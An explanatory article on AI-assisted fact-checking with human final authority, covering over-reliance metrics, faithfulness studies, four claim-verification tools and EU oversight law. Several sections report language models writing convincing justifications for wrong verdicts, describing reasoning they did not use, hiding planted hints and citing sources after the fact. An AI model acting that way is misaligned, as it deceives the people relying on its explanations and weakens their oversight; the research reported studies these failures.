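# Claim verification in which an AI explains and a person decides

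## How a person and an AI check a claim together

Claim verification means judging whether a statement is true, or whether a given body of evidence supports it. Fact-checkers at organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Full Fact do this for speeches, news stories and viral posts, and scientific reviewers do something similar when they ask what a set of studies shows. In the AI-assisted form, a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) finds evidence, proposes an answer and writes out reasons for it. A person then reads the reasons and decides the answer. AI assistance is attractive largely because there are so many claims to check. Das, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, observed that human fact-checkers struggle to match the scale of the internet, and expected practical tools to keep a person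 in the process rather than automate all of it.

The AI usually goes through the four stages described in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021): claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. In the arrangement described here, the person starts work once the AI has finished.

### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, a reader writes to a local newspaper that the Millbrook swimming pool closed because it failed its water inspection, and an editor has to decide whether the paper can repeat the claim.

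The reader's statement is a *claim*, a statement whose truth, or whose support in a given body of evidence, someone has to judge. Not every sentence is a claim. Das and colleagues contrast a person's favourite genre of music, which is a matter of taste, with an Olympic gold medal, which anyone can look up in a list of winners. The pool claim is checkable, but it has two parts, that the pool closed and that a failed inspection was the reason.

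The editor enters the claim and the system searches for *evidence*, meaning the source passages or studies on which a verdict should rest, not the model's account of them. It returns an inspector's report from 10 February and a council notice from 3 March. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that automated fact-checking assumes the evidence documents are factual, so they have to be trustworthy. Das and colleagues add that a retrieved document may itself need checking, and they cite work by Hasanain and Elsayed in which search engines tuned for relevance seldom found the evidence most useful for reaching a verdict. If the search had missed the council notice, the editor would have had little chance of catching the problem that comes next.

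The model now proposes a *verdict*, the label given to a claim. Three labels are common: "supported", "contradicted" (many researchers write "refuted") and "not enough evidence". The third is a proper result and no admission of failure, since readers may gain something from learning that nobody can settle a claim either way. For the pool, the model proposes "supported". Beneath the label stands a *rationale*, the text in which a model gives reasons for its verdict:

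> The February inspection raised a concern about chlorine at the pool. The council closed the pool three weeks later. The closure therefore followed from the inspection.

The model's explanation reads well and its dates are correct, but the editor still opens the two documents. The inspector passed the water, and the remark about chlorine was about the cupboard where staff kept it. In its notice, the council gives a leaking roof as the reason for closing. She changes the verdict to "contradicted" and records it. A well-designed system stores the model's original proposal beside her verdict, because both are needed to work out later how often she followed the model and how often she corrected it.

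The editor has *final authority*, the power to settle the verdict that the newspaper records or acts on, whatever the AI proposed. To measure how well she uses it, researchers need a *ground truth*, an independently established correct verdict against which they can score answers. Experimenters choose claims for which they have a ground truth, but an editor doesn't have one in her ordinary work. This is one reason why results are easier to get from experiments than from newsrooms.

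With a ground truth in hand, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | The person keeps the AI's verdict | The person changes the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict is right | Correct result | *Under-reliance*: rejecting an AI verdict that is right |
| The AI's verdict is wrong | *Over-reliance*: accepting an AI verdict that is wrong | Correct result, if the new verdict is the right one |

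Two rates summarise the table. The *acceptance rate* is the share of correct AI verdicts that the person keeps. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong AI verdicts that the person replaces with the right one. Because there are three labels, a person can reject a wrong verdict and still choose another wrong one. For example, if both "supported" and "not enough evidence" are wrong, an editor who rejects the AI's "supported" verdict and chooses "not enough evidence" has avoided over-reliance but still given the wrong answer.

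### Verdict, rationale and evidence

A screen can show the verdict alone, the verdict with its rationale, or both with the evidence. Das and colleagues warn that people may ignore or distrust a bare verdict, which is a reason to add the rationale. They also distinguish an explanation, which has to be short and suited to its reader, from evidence, which can run to many long documents. A short explanation is useful, but people can end up reading it instead of the documents it describes.

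The pool rationale got the evidence wrong by turning a remark about storage into a cause of closure. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, produced errors of this kind on purpose by fixing a wrong verdict in a model's output and letting the model write the justification around it. The study used real-world claims and LLaDA-8B, a fairly small model that fills in all parts of its answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. In 44% of cases the text contradicted the imposed verdict and backed the correct one. In the other 56% it defended the error, mostly through faulty logic (37%) and sometimes through invented facts (13%). One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been an item on the agenda in question, but the justification treated "never listed"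 as "removed". Imposing a wrong verdict is artificial, so the 56% does not measure how often such a model defends its own mistakes, but it does show that the model can easily write a readable case for a false verdict.

A rationale can also misreport how the model reached its answer, even when every statement in it is true. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they worked together. They collect cases of written reasoning that fails this test. In one, researchers traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits from column to column. In another,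 experimenters put an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. An editor who types "I'm fairly sure this is true" above a claim may be giving the model a similar hint.

Researchers disagree about how much such omissions matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, much as a summary leaves things out. In its experiments, sampling a model's reasoning more times raised measured faithfulness for one kind of hint, to nearly 0.9 in one of three models, but made little difference for two other kinds. Barez and colleagues themselves accept that tests of this type can overstate the problem, and that a faithful account need not list every internal step.

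If the editor opens the documents, the dispute over faithfulness matters less than it might seem. Whether the inspector passed the water does not depend on how the model arrived at "supported". Faithfulness becomes pressing when she treats the rationale as proof that someone or something has already read the documents.

Citations do not remove the difficulty, because a model may arrive at an answer without regard to the documents and then search them for support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model write its answer from retrieved passages.) Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. Asked who plays the Joker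 in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they pasted the four words into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. The citation moved in this way for between 9% and 15% of the sentences tested across three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for about 3% in a fourth set with web passages. Their model was small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones. Because the answer about Ledger was right both times, only a reader who opened the cartoon summary would have noticed that it did not support the answer.

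### Holding authority and judging independently

A second editor at the same newspaper, with the same screen and powers, might click "accept" on every claim. He would have the same final authority as his colleague, since no verdict is printed without his approval, but his acceptance rate would be 100% and his recovery rate zero. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) would describe his click as a gate, a step without which the process yields no decision, but not as oversight, because he approves every output without real judgement and so checks nothing.

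Baum and Laux treat a person's causal role and the source of that person's judgement as separate questions. Two people can have the same role in a process while one forms a judgement independently of the system and the other forms it through the system. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. They allow for degrees of independence, and reading habits probably affect the degree. The editor who read the inspector's report could have reached "contradicted" without the model, but an editor who reads only the rationale is judging the model's description of the report and has nothing to check it against if it is wrong.

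Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. Final authority gives the person the power at most, and sometimes not even that. The person may have only what they call "pseudo-options", choices that seem to make a difference but don't, such as an override button whose signal nobody acts on. A person checking a claim has to get the knowledge from the evidence.

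*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, tends to erode independent judgement. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition on which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can happen even if the second editor isn't lazy. If the model has been right forty times in a row, opening the documents for the forty-first claim feels like wasted effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 participants consult an AI assistant on short reasoning puzzles and secretly varied its accuracy. Accurate advice improved people's scores, and faulty advice pushed them below the scores of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised confidence, even when it led people to wrong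 answers. These results may not carry over fully to claim checking, because the participants had no documents like the inspector's report to open.

### Two comparisons

Researchers can test how well a person and an AI work together by comparing the pair with the person alone or with the AI alone, and the two comparisons often give different answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a task in which fake hotel reviews had to be spotted. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI, so a manager who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone.

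When an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can gain a great deal by following most of its advice, even if she overturns more right verdicts than wrong ones. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 claims correctly. If an editor wrongly overturns eight of those verdicts and corrects five of the 20 wrong ones, she gets 77 right. If she would have got 60 right by herself, the AI has helped her considerably, though it would have done slightly better alone.

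*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In the same set of experiments, people identifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the condition for complementarity more explicitly: the person has to correct some of the AI's errors, and the AI has to correct some of the person's.

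The hotel review result is closer to the usual pattern than the bird result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, pools experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35). These averages cover many kinds of task besides checking claims, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI by itself. Most of this research can therefore show that people did better with AI, but not whether they and the AI together did better than the AI alone. That may be enough where law or ethics rules out full automation, but it doesn't justify giving the person the final say on grounds of accuracy.

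Overall accuracy can also hide what the person contributed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a reader who blindly accepts every answer also scores 90%. The paper therefore gives right and wrong answers equal weight when measuring whether a justification helps a reader tell them apart. In a small study reported in the paper, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The justifications did not improve accuracy in this study, but a gap of under three points among 19 people settles very little, and a good student can check a mathematics answer without any documents.

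Studies of claim verification need to test whether reading the AI's rationale helps people keep its correct verdicts and overturn its wrong ones. A rationale that merely persuades will lead people to accept more verdicts whether or not they are correct, so they will catch fewer of the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, their overall accuracy may still rise.

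## Systems that leave the verdict to the user

Several research groups have built tools in which a user reads a model's reasons and then makes the final decision. The tools differ in what the user can change: the label, the weight of a source, the passages that count as evidence, or the model's written reasoning. *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models* (Liang and Sonntag, 2025) describes a tool for medical claims in which the user can change the label. It resembles the newspaper's arrangement, with published studies in place of council notices. Its developers tested the model's accuracy and, on a small scale, its effect on users.

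### From a medical claim to a label

The user picks a claim, and the system searches a database of scientific papers with BM25, an old and widely used ranking formula. A paper scores higher the more of the claim's words it contains, and rare words count more than common ones. The formula also corrects for length so that long papers don't rank higher merely because they contain more words. Because BM25 matches words rather than meanings, a relevant study that uses different vocabulary may rank too low for the user to see it.

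For each study, the system uses a language model to classify the study as supporting the claim, contradicting it or giving too little information to decide. Computer scientists call this task natural language inference. Liang and Sonntag split it into three prompts and call the result CoENLI, for Chain of Evidence-Based Natural Language Inference. The model first interprets the key terms in the claim. It then picks out the relevant facts in the study and compares each part of the claim with them. Finally, it reviews its output and gives a label.

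Their example uses an international survey of mental disorders, which found that 76.3% to 85.4% of serious cases in less-developed countries had received no treatment in the previous 12 months. The survey supports the claim that 76–85% of people with severe mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment. Even this easy case needs some interpretation, because the model has to match "severe" with "serious" and "no treatment" with none in the past year. The survey contradicts a rival claim that the share is 10–20%.

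The model labelled the rival claim correctly, but its comparison included arguments for all three labels. Under a heading for supportive evidence, it listed the 76–85% finding as support for the 10–20% claim, on the grounds that both pointed to an unmet need for treatment. It then described the survey's figures as far higher than the claim's, and added that the survey did not isolate the 10–20% figure. Someone who read only the section under the first heading would have come away with the wrong answer.

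The screen colours some words red and others blue to show which parts of the comparison mattered. The colours come from SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are words, and the result is the model's score for a label. SHAP measures how the score changes when a word is added to different combinations of the other words, then averages the changes.

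In an invented example, a model gives "contradict" a probability of 0.5 when two phrases are both missing, 0.9 when only "far higher" is present, 0.3 when only "is supported" is present, and 0.8 when both are present. Adding "far higher" raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45, and it appears in red. For "is supported", the changes are −0.2 and −0.1, so its SHAP value is −0.15 and it appears in blue. The two values add up to 0.3, the rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

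The coloured words come from the model's comparison, not from the study. If the comparison misquotes the study, SHAP will show which of the misquoted words affected the label, but the user will still have to open the study to find the misquotation. In the version that users tried, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the comparison and a smaller open model chose the label based on it. The colours therefore showed how GPT-4o-mini's words affected the smaller model's choice, but didn't explain why GPT-4o-mini had written them.

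Liang and Sonntag measured accuracy on two sets of expert-written claims, NLI4CT (about clinical trial reports) and SciFact (about research abstracts). They used the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns a label and what share of the claims that belong under that label it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives results for three of their six models.

| Model | Test set | Bare question | "Step by step" prompt | CoENLI | CoENLI with GPT-4o-mini's comparison |
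|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | NLI4CT | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | SciFact | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NLI4CT | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciFact | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3 14B | NLI4CT | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 14B | SciFact | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

CoENLI beat the other two prompts for all six models on both sets. The last column, the one that matters for users, shows that highlighting lowers scores. The version with coloured words, in which small open models read GPT-4o-mini's comparison, scored 0.80 to 0.82 and 0.89 to 0.90, about four to six points below GPT-4o-mini by itself (0.86 and 0.94).

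The system also lets users compare the answers of several models, which should help them notice possible errors when the models disagree. But small models given the same GPT-4o-mini comparison will probably share its mistakes. On NLI4CT, their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 when each wrote its own comparison, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 when they used GPT-4o-mini's.

Neither test covered the third label, "not enough information". Every claim in the two sets came with a study that either supported or contradicted it. But in ordinary use, a BM25 search returns its best matches even when they don't settle the claim, so that label should often be the right answer. The F1 scores don't measure how well the models recognise those cases.

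### Four students and a rise in agreement

Four medical students then used the system. Each independently judged 20 SciFact claims against five retrieved studies per claim, which makes 100 claim-study pairs. Liang and Sonntag measured how far the students agreed with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

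Kappa was 0.74 without the written comparison and the SHAP colours, and 0.81 with them. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and the rise would mean that two students agreed on about 87 pairs in 100 instead of 83. That difference could easily be luck, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't explain how it combined four raters, although Cohen's kappa compares only two at a time.

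Even if the rise is real, the students may have agreed more because they found the right answers or because they left more of the model's labels unchanged. Nobody could check whether they agreed on the right answers, because the claims came from the part of SciFact whose correct labels are withheld from the public. Liang and Sonntag suggest that the explanations fostered trust, so the students changed fewer of the model's labels and therefore agreed more with one another. This is plausible, but changing fewer labels is an improvement only if the labels were right.

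Suppose the model mislabels 12 of the 100 pairs. Without explanations, each student catches six of the 12, but not the same six, so they disagree on several pairs. With explanations that read well, each catches only two. They now disagree less, so kappa rises, but their recovery rate drops from 50% to 17%. Kappa would also rise if the explanations persuaded students to stop overturning correct labels, but then their accuracy would improve. Two students who accepted every label would reach a perfect kappa of 1, however many of the labels were wrong.

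Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, though they worked no faster. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they had not just stopped reading. The model scored higher when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key. The experiment shows that people who review a model's labels can end up agreeing with it, and that a developer who then treats their labels as ground truth will overrate the model. It cannot show that anyone's judgement got worse, because themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion.

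Liang and Sonntag could have separated the two causes fairly easily by including claims from the second part of SciFact, which they had already used for their F1 scores. Its labels are public, so they would have had an answer key for at least some of the pairs. All four students rated the transparency of the model's reasoning 4 out of 5, but that doesn't show whether the reasoning was correct.

### Justifications written to order

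One student complained that the model "sometimes overlooked the smallest details in the claim". Liang and Sonntag give an example from two clinical trials. The claim was that nobody in one trial received any of three named drugs, while everybody in the other trial received them. The model concluded that the evidence supported this because all participants in the other trial got the drugs in "either Arm A or Arm B". But the arms, or groups of participants, received different drugs, so not everybody necessarily got all three. The rationale was useful here because the word "either" could have alerted a careful reader to the mistake.

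Liang and Sonntag responded by adding a feedback loop, in which the user points out the missed detail and the model produces a new label and justification. In the original design, the user picks a new label and the model writes a justification for it. Because the user now supplies a reason instead of a label, the model could still reach a different answer from hers. They do not report testing the loop, which may correct the model's errors or teach users that objecting is enough to change the model's answer.

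A justification for a label that the user has already chosen is easier to assess. If a student changed the label on the 10–20% claim to "support", the model could open its justification with its earlier comparison, which had already called the claim supported. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examined how models acting as judges explain their decisions after being shown a label. Even when a model's decision stayed the same, its explanation differed greatly from the one it had written without seeing a label, by about 0.75 to 0.81 on the study's measure of distance. Not all of that distance is rationalisation, since two explanations written without a label would also differ. But in the more easily swayed models, a placebo label pulled the wording towards it about as strongly as a real one did.

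A text that a model writes to support a user's label is evidence for that label only if the model would have been less likely to write one for a wrong label, so a model that supports every label provides no evidence. In Devasier's experiment, the model defended 56% of the wrong verdicts imposed on it, so its supporting texts provide some. If a user's labels are right 80% of the time, and the model supports every right label and 56% of the wrong ones, a supporting text raises the chance that the label is right from 80% to about 88%. A chat model simply instructed to justify the user's choice would probably support wrong labels more often, which would shrink the gain towards zero.

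Zhu and colleagues also give reason to doubt that rewording helps. They rewrote justifications in other styles and with better-calibrated expressions of confidence, but neither change helped the readers, which were other language models in this part of the study, tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting did help when it added new information, such as the result of an outside fact-check or a comparison with the model's other answers to the same question. When a user changes the label, the new justification normally draws on the same study as the old one.

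Text that the model writes after the user changes a label can still save her some typing. If she changed the label for a good reason and the text happens to state that reason, she has a decent draft for the file. But the next person to read the file may mistake the paragraph for a separate assessment that confirmed her choice. A system can reduce that risk by recording that the label came before the text, and by asking the user for a sentence of her own before the model writes anything.

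### Changing the sources or the evidence

Changing a label overrules the model's verdict but doesn't correct the error behind it. Other designs let the user change the judgments that lead to the verdict. *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018), which predates the current kind of language model, presented a fact-checking page with sliders. The system found news articles about a claim, estimated whether each headline supported or denied it and how reputable each source was, and combined these estimates into a verdict with a stated level of confidence. The user could adjust any source's reputation or any headline's stance, and the verdict changed at once.

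Unlike a written rationale, the sliders showed the actual numbers used to calculate the verdict, and a user who lowered a source's reputation changed one of those numbers. Nguyen and colleagues chose simple linear models over more powerful neural networks to make this possible. The choice sacrificed some accuracy, and each of the two models, one for headlines and one for claims, was right about 70% of the time.

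They ran three experiments with crowdworkers on the same five claims. In the first, 113 people judged the claims from a list of headlines and sources, and about half of them also saw the system's estimates. The accuracy of those estimates varied widely. For a false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods had failed a drug test, the system misclassified 80% of the headlines, apparently because its training data included many supportive headlines that named him in a different story. Each misclassified headline that people saw was associated with a larger error in their own judgement (p = 0.014), and each correctly classified one with a smaller error (p = 0.064, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The increase in error per wrong estimate was somewhat larger than the decrease per right one.

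The second experiment gave 58 people working sliders and 51 people fixed ones, and awarded up to 20 points per claim for confident correct answers. The group with working sliders averaged 1.7 points more per claim, a difference that chance could well explain (p = 0.166). Its members tended to do better on the three claims where the system was less accurate, and some did worse on the two where it was already right. Within that group, people who moved the sliders scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that adjusting the sliders on the first claim taught people to distrust the system later. That is possible, but both groups also learned the correct answer after each claim. The third experiment tested whether the points had made a difference and found no sign that they had.

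Nguyen and colleagues also warn that this much control lets a user who dislikes the verdict lower the reputation of every source behind it until the verdict changes. The system would then appear to confirm what she already believed, and nothing on the screen would distinguish her changes from an expert's corrections.

Some newer work applies the same idea to arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength, and a fixed formula turns the strengths into a verdict. The user can change a strength or add and remove arguments. With this formula, strengthening an argument in favour never lowers the claim's score. This makes the effect of a change predictable, but the verdict can still be wrong if the user strengthens a bad argument.

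Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) presented FaxPlainAC as a way to collect corrections from users, who can change both the verdict and the evidence. The system retrieves Wikipedia pages, and one model highlights words as evidence. A second model receives only those words, with dots replacing the rest, and classifies the page as supporting or refuting the claim. The user therefore knows exactly which words the verdict was based on, but not why the first model selected them.

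For the claim "Microsoft is a Chinese company", the system returned three pages. The model chose the label "supports" based on a page about companies in China, and "refutes" based on a page that described Microsoft as an American multinational. The third page had nothing to do with Microsoft's nationality. The user can mark a page as misleading or irrelevant, correct the label, and switch the highlighting of individual words on or off. The system shows the first 30 sentences of each page by default, and the user can ask for more.

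FaxPlainAC stores the user's corrections in a database for retraining the model later, whereas a correction on the slider page changes the verdict in front of the user. If a user of FaxPlainAC approves a wrong highlight out of habit, that approval teaches the next version of the model to repeat the mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe no experiment with users.

### Editing the model's reasoning

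*CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious of these designs, in which an expert can change the model's reasoning. Many recent models write a long "thinking trace" before they answer. The expert reads this trace and comments on it in ordinary language. A small language model, the editor, turns each comment into one of three kinds of edit. A *remove* edit deletes a step of the reasoning, a *modify* edit replaces a step with a corrected one, and a *guide* edit adds an instruction at the end about how to continue. The main model then continues from the edited trace, with its old verdict removed, and reaches a new one. The expert can repeat this until she is satisfied.

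In one example, the model relied on an inauthentic source, treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns, and wrongly concluded that the claim was true. An expert could ask the model to remove the step that used the source, change "guns" to "assault weapons" in another step, and consider where the claim had been spreading.

She could make the same three comments in an ordinary chat. Sahnan and colleagues argue that editing is better, because in a chat the faulty reasoning stays in the text that the model reads before it answers again, with the expert's objection merely added below. They put the argument as a theorem. Let L* be the lowest expected error that the model can reach from any text without the faulty step. They assume that the expert's feedback has to pass through a model of the same limited capacity in both cases, so that neither method has an advantage in understanding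 it. They also assume that as long as the faulty step remains and still influences the verdict, the expected error stays at least some amount β above L*. Then:

error of the best chat ≥ L* + β > L* ≥ error of the best edit

Clearer or longer feedback cannot close the gap, because β comes from the presence of the faulty step, not from a lack of information.

The proof is short because the assumption about β contains most of the conclusion. If a model can disregard a step after an expert says it is wrong, β is zero and the advantage disappears. The last part of the inequality also requires that the editor be able to produce the best error-free text. The theorem compares the best possible chat with the best possible edit, but the actual editor is a model with only three billion parameters (adjustable internal values) that may misunderstand a comment and delete a good step.

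Devasier offers some experimental evidence that models may be held back by their earlier mistakes. When he gave LLaDA-8B its own faulty justifications and asked only for a verdict, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the justifications were written by people. However, no expert pointed out the faults to that model, and it generates text differently from the models Sahnan and colleagues used.

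The paper's own results fit the theorem less well. One variant switched off removing and modifying, so faulty steps stayed in place and the editor could only add guidance. If deletion were the main source of the benefit, this variant should have done little better than a chat. It had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.31 on two sets of claims, close to the full system's 0.28 and 0.32 and above the chat's 0.24 and 0.28. The advantage over chat also tended to shrink with larger models. On the harder set, it was eight points with a 14-billion-parameter model, four with a related 32-billion one and two with a 70-billion one.

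The harder set has 172 claims from Snopes that are neither wholly true nor wholly false, and the other has 987 claims from four fact-checking websites. No expert could comment on over a thousand claims several times each, so Sahnan and colleagues used another language model in the expert's place. They gave it the published fact-check, including the correct label, and had it write feedback for up to three rounds. With this feedback, Co-FactChecker beat the unaided model by 11 points on the larger set and nine on the Snopes set. Its four-point lead over chat is much less certain, because both 95% confidence intervals (−4 to 12 points and −0.1 to 14 points) include zero.

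Because the stand-in has access to the answer, the scores measure how well a model can be steered by someone who already knows the correct verdict. The F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.32 show that it can't be steered very well. A real expert who was that sure of the verdict would simply enter it. The simulation leaves out the experts the tool is supposed to help, who don't know the answer yet and may give feedback that is half right or wrong.

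Editing did produce a better record of the reasoning. Sahnan and colleagues scored how well each trace matched the published fact-check. On the larger set, the edited traces scored 0.36, against 0.23 for the chat's last trace. Part of the gap arose because a chat spreads its reasoning over several replies. When the researchers joined the replies and had a model summarise them, the chat's score rose to 0.32.

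They then tried the system with five people, two from leading fact-checking organisations and three researchers in the field. Each worked through three rounds of feedback by chat and by editing, on claims drawn from a set of 14. The participants preferred editing overall and found the edited trace easier to use, although they recorded several ties and some cases in which both methods performed badly. When asked whether such collaboration would speed up their work, they gave an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential".

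The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. In the chat version, the model sometimes lost track of which claim it was checking. In the editing version, it once misinterpreted a comment and made the wrong changes, which the participant had trouble correcting. Another participant didn't notice for a couple of rounds that the trace was changing. Participants also found that both versions speculated when there was too little evidence and were hard to correct. This matters more because fact-checkers already distrust tools that try to automate the verdict.

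Editing in place also makes a decision harder to audit later. The final trace reads as one argument by the model, although some of its steps came from the expert. Unless the system keeps the earlier versions, a colleague cannot tell which conclusions the model reached by itself.

### What a system paper can establish

| System | What the user can change | What follows from the change | Tests with people |
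|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Sonntag | The label; later, comments on missed details | The model writes a justification, or a new label and justification | 4 medical students; agreement and ratings |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Source reputation and headline stance | The verdict updates at once | 328 crowdworkers in three experiments; accuracy on five claims |
| FaxPlainAC | The label and the highlighted evidence | The correction is available for later retraining | None |
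| Co-FactChecker | Steps in the reasoning | The model reasons on to a new verdict | 5 people; preferences and comments |

Papers like these can show that a design works mechanically and measure its model's accuracy on a given set of claims. They can also reveal unexpected failures, such as a tool that fails to retain the claim. Of the four, only the slider study compared people's verdicts with known answers. It found that the model misled people when it was wrong, and that letting them correct it had no clear benefit. The other three give users control but don't measure whether they use it well.

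The acceptance and recovery rates are missing, and measuring them takes more people than a system paper usually has. Suppose Liang and Sonntag's four students had worked on pairs with known answers, and the model had been right on 90 of the 100. Each student would have seen ten wrong labels, for a total of 40 chances to correct the model. A recovery rate of 50% based on 40 decisions has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and in practice the margin would be wider because all four students would have seen the same ten mistakes. Researchers can get more wrong labels by picking claims the model often gets wrong, but then users see errors far more often than they would in ordinary work and may become more watchful.

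## Laws and guidance that give a person the final decision

In the tools described so far, developers chose to leave the verdict to the user. In some fields the law requires this. The three texts discussed here may apply to a similar tool when it checks a claim about a patient, a borrower or a job applicant. Lawmakers did not write them for newsrooms, and the texts largely do not cover an editor checking a claim about a swimming pool. The texts also try to define in detail what a person needs in order to make the final decision when using a machine.

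### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current wording, available online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that supplies such a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

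These requirements go beyond a nominal right to override. A claim-checking tool with a verdict and a "reject" button but no evidence would probably not meet them, because its users would have little basis for interpreting the verdict. But suppliers have to meet the requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", and their duty is to make good oversight possible. Article 26(2) adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The newspaper's second editor could have all three, and a well-designed screen, and still accept every verdict without checking it.

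*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias because it falls mainly on suppliers, would be hard to enforce, and does too little about how a system's design and setting can cause the bias. An inspector can easily check whether a supplier put a warning in the manual, but would find it much harder to check whether a reviewer remembered the warning after forty claims, or whether it helped when she had two minutes to decide.

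The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because two people who rely on the same AI rationale are likely to make the same mistake. Here the Act requires people to actually check each identification, not just to be able to. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

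The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that explain how suppliers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A newspaper's fact-checking tool does not obviously belong to any of these fields, but a newspaper that uses one already has a lighter duty to help its staff understand AI.

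### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to demand that a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

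An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a human. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

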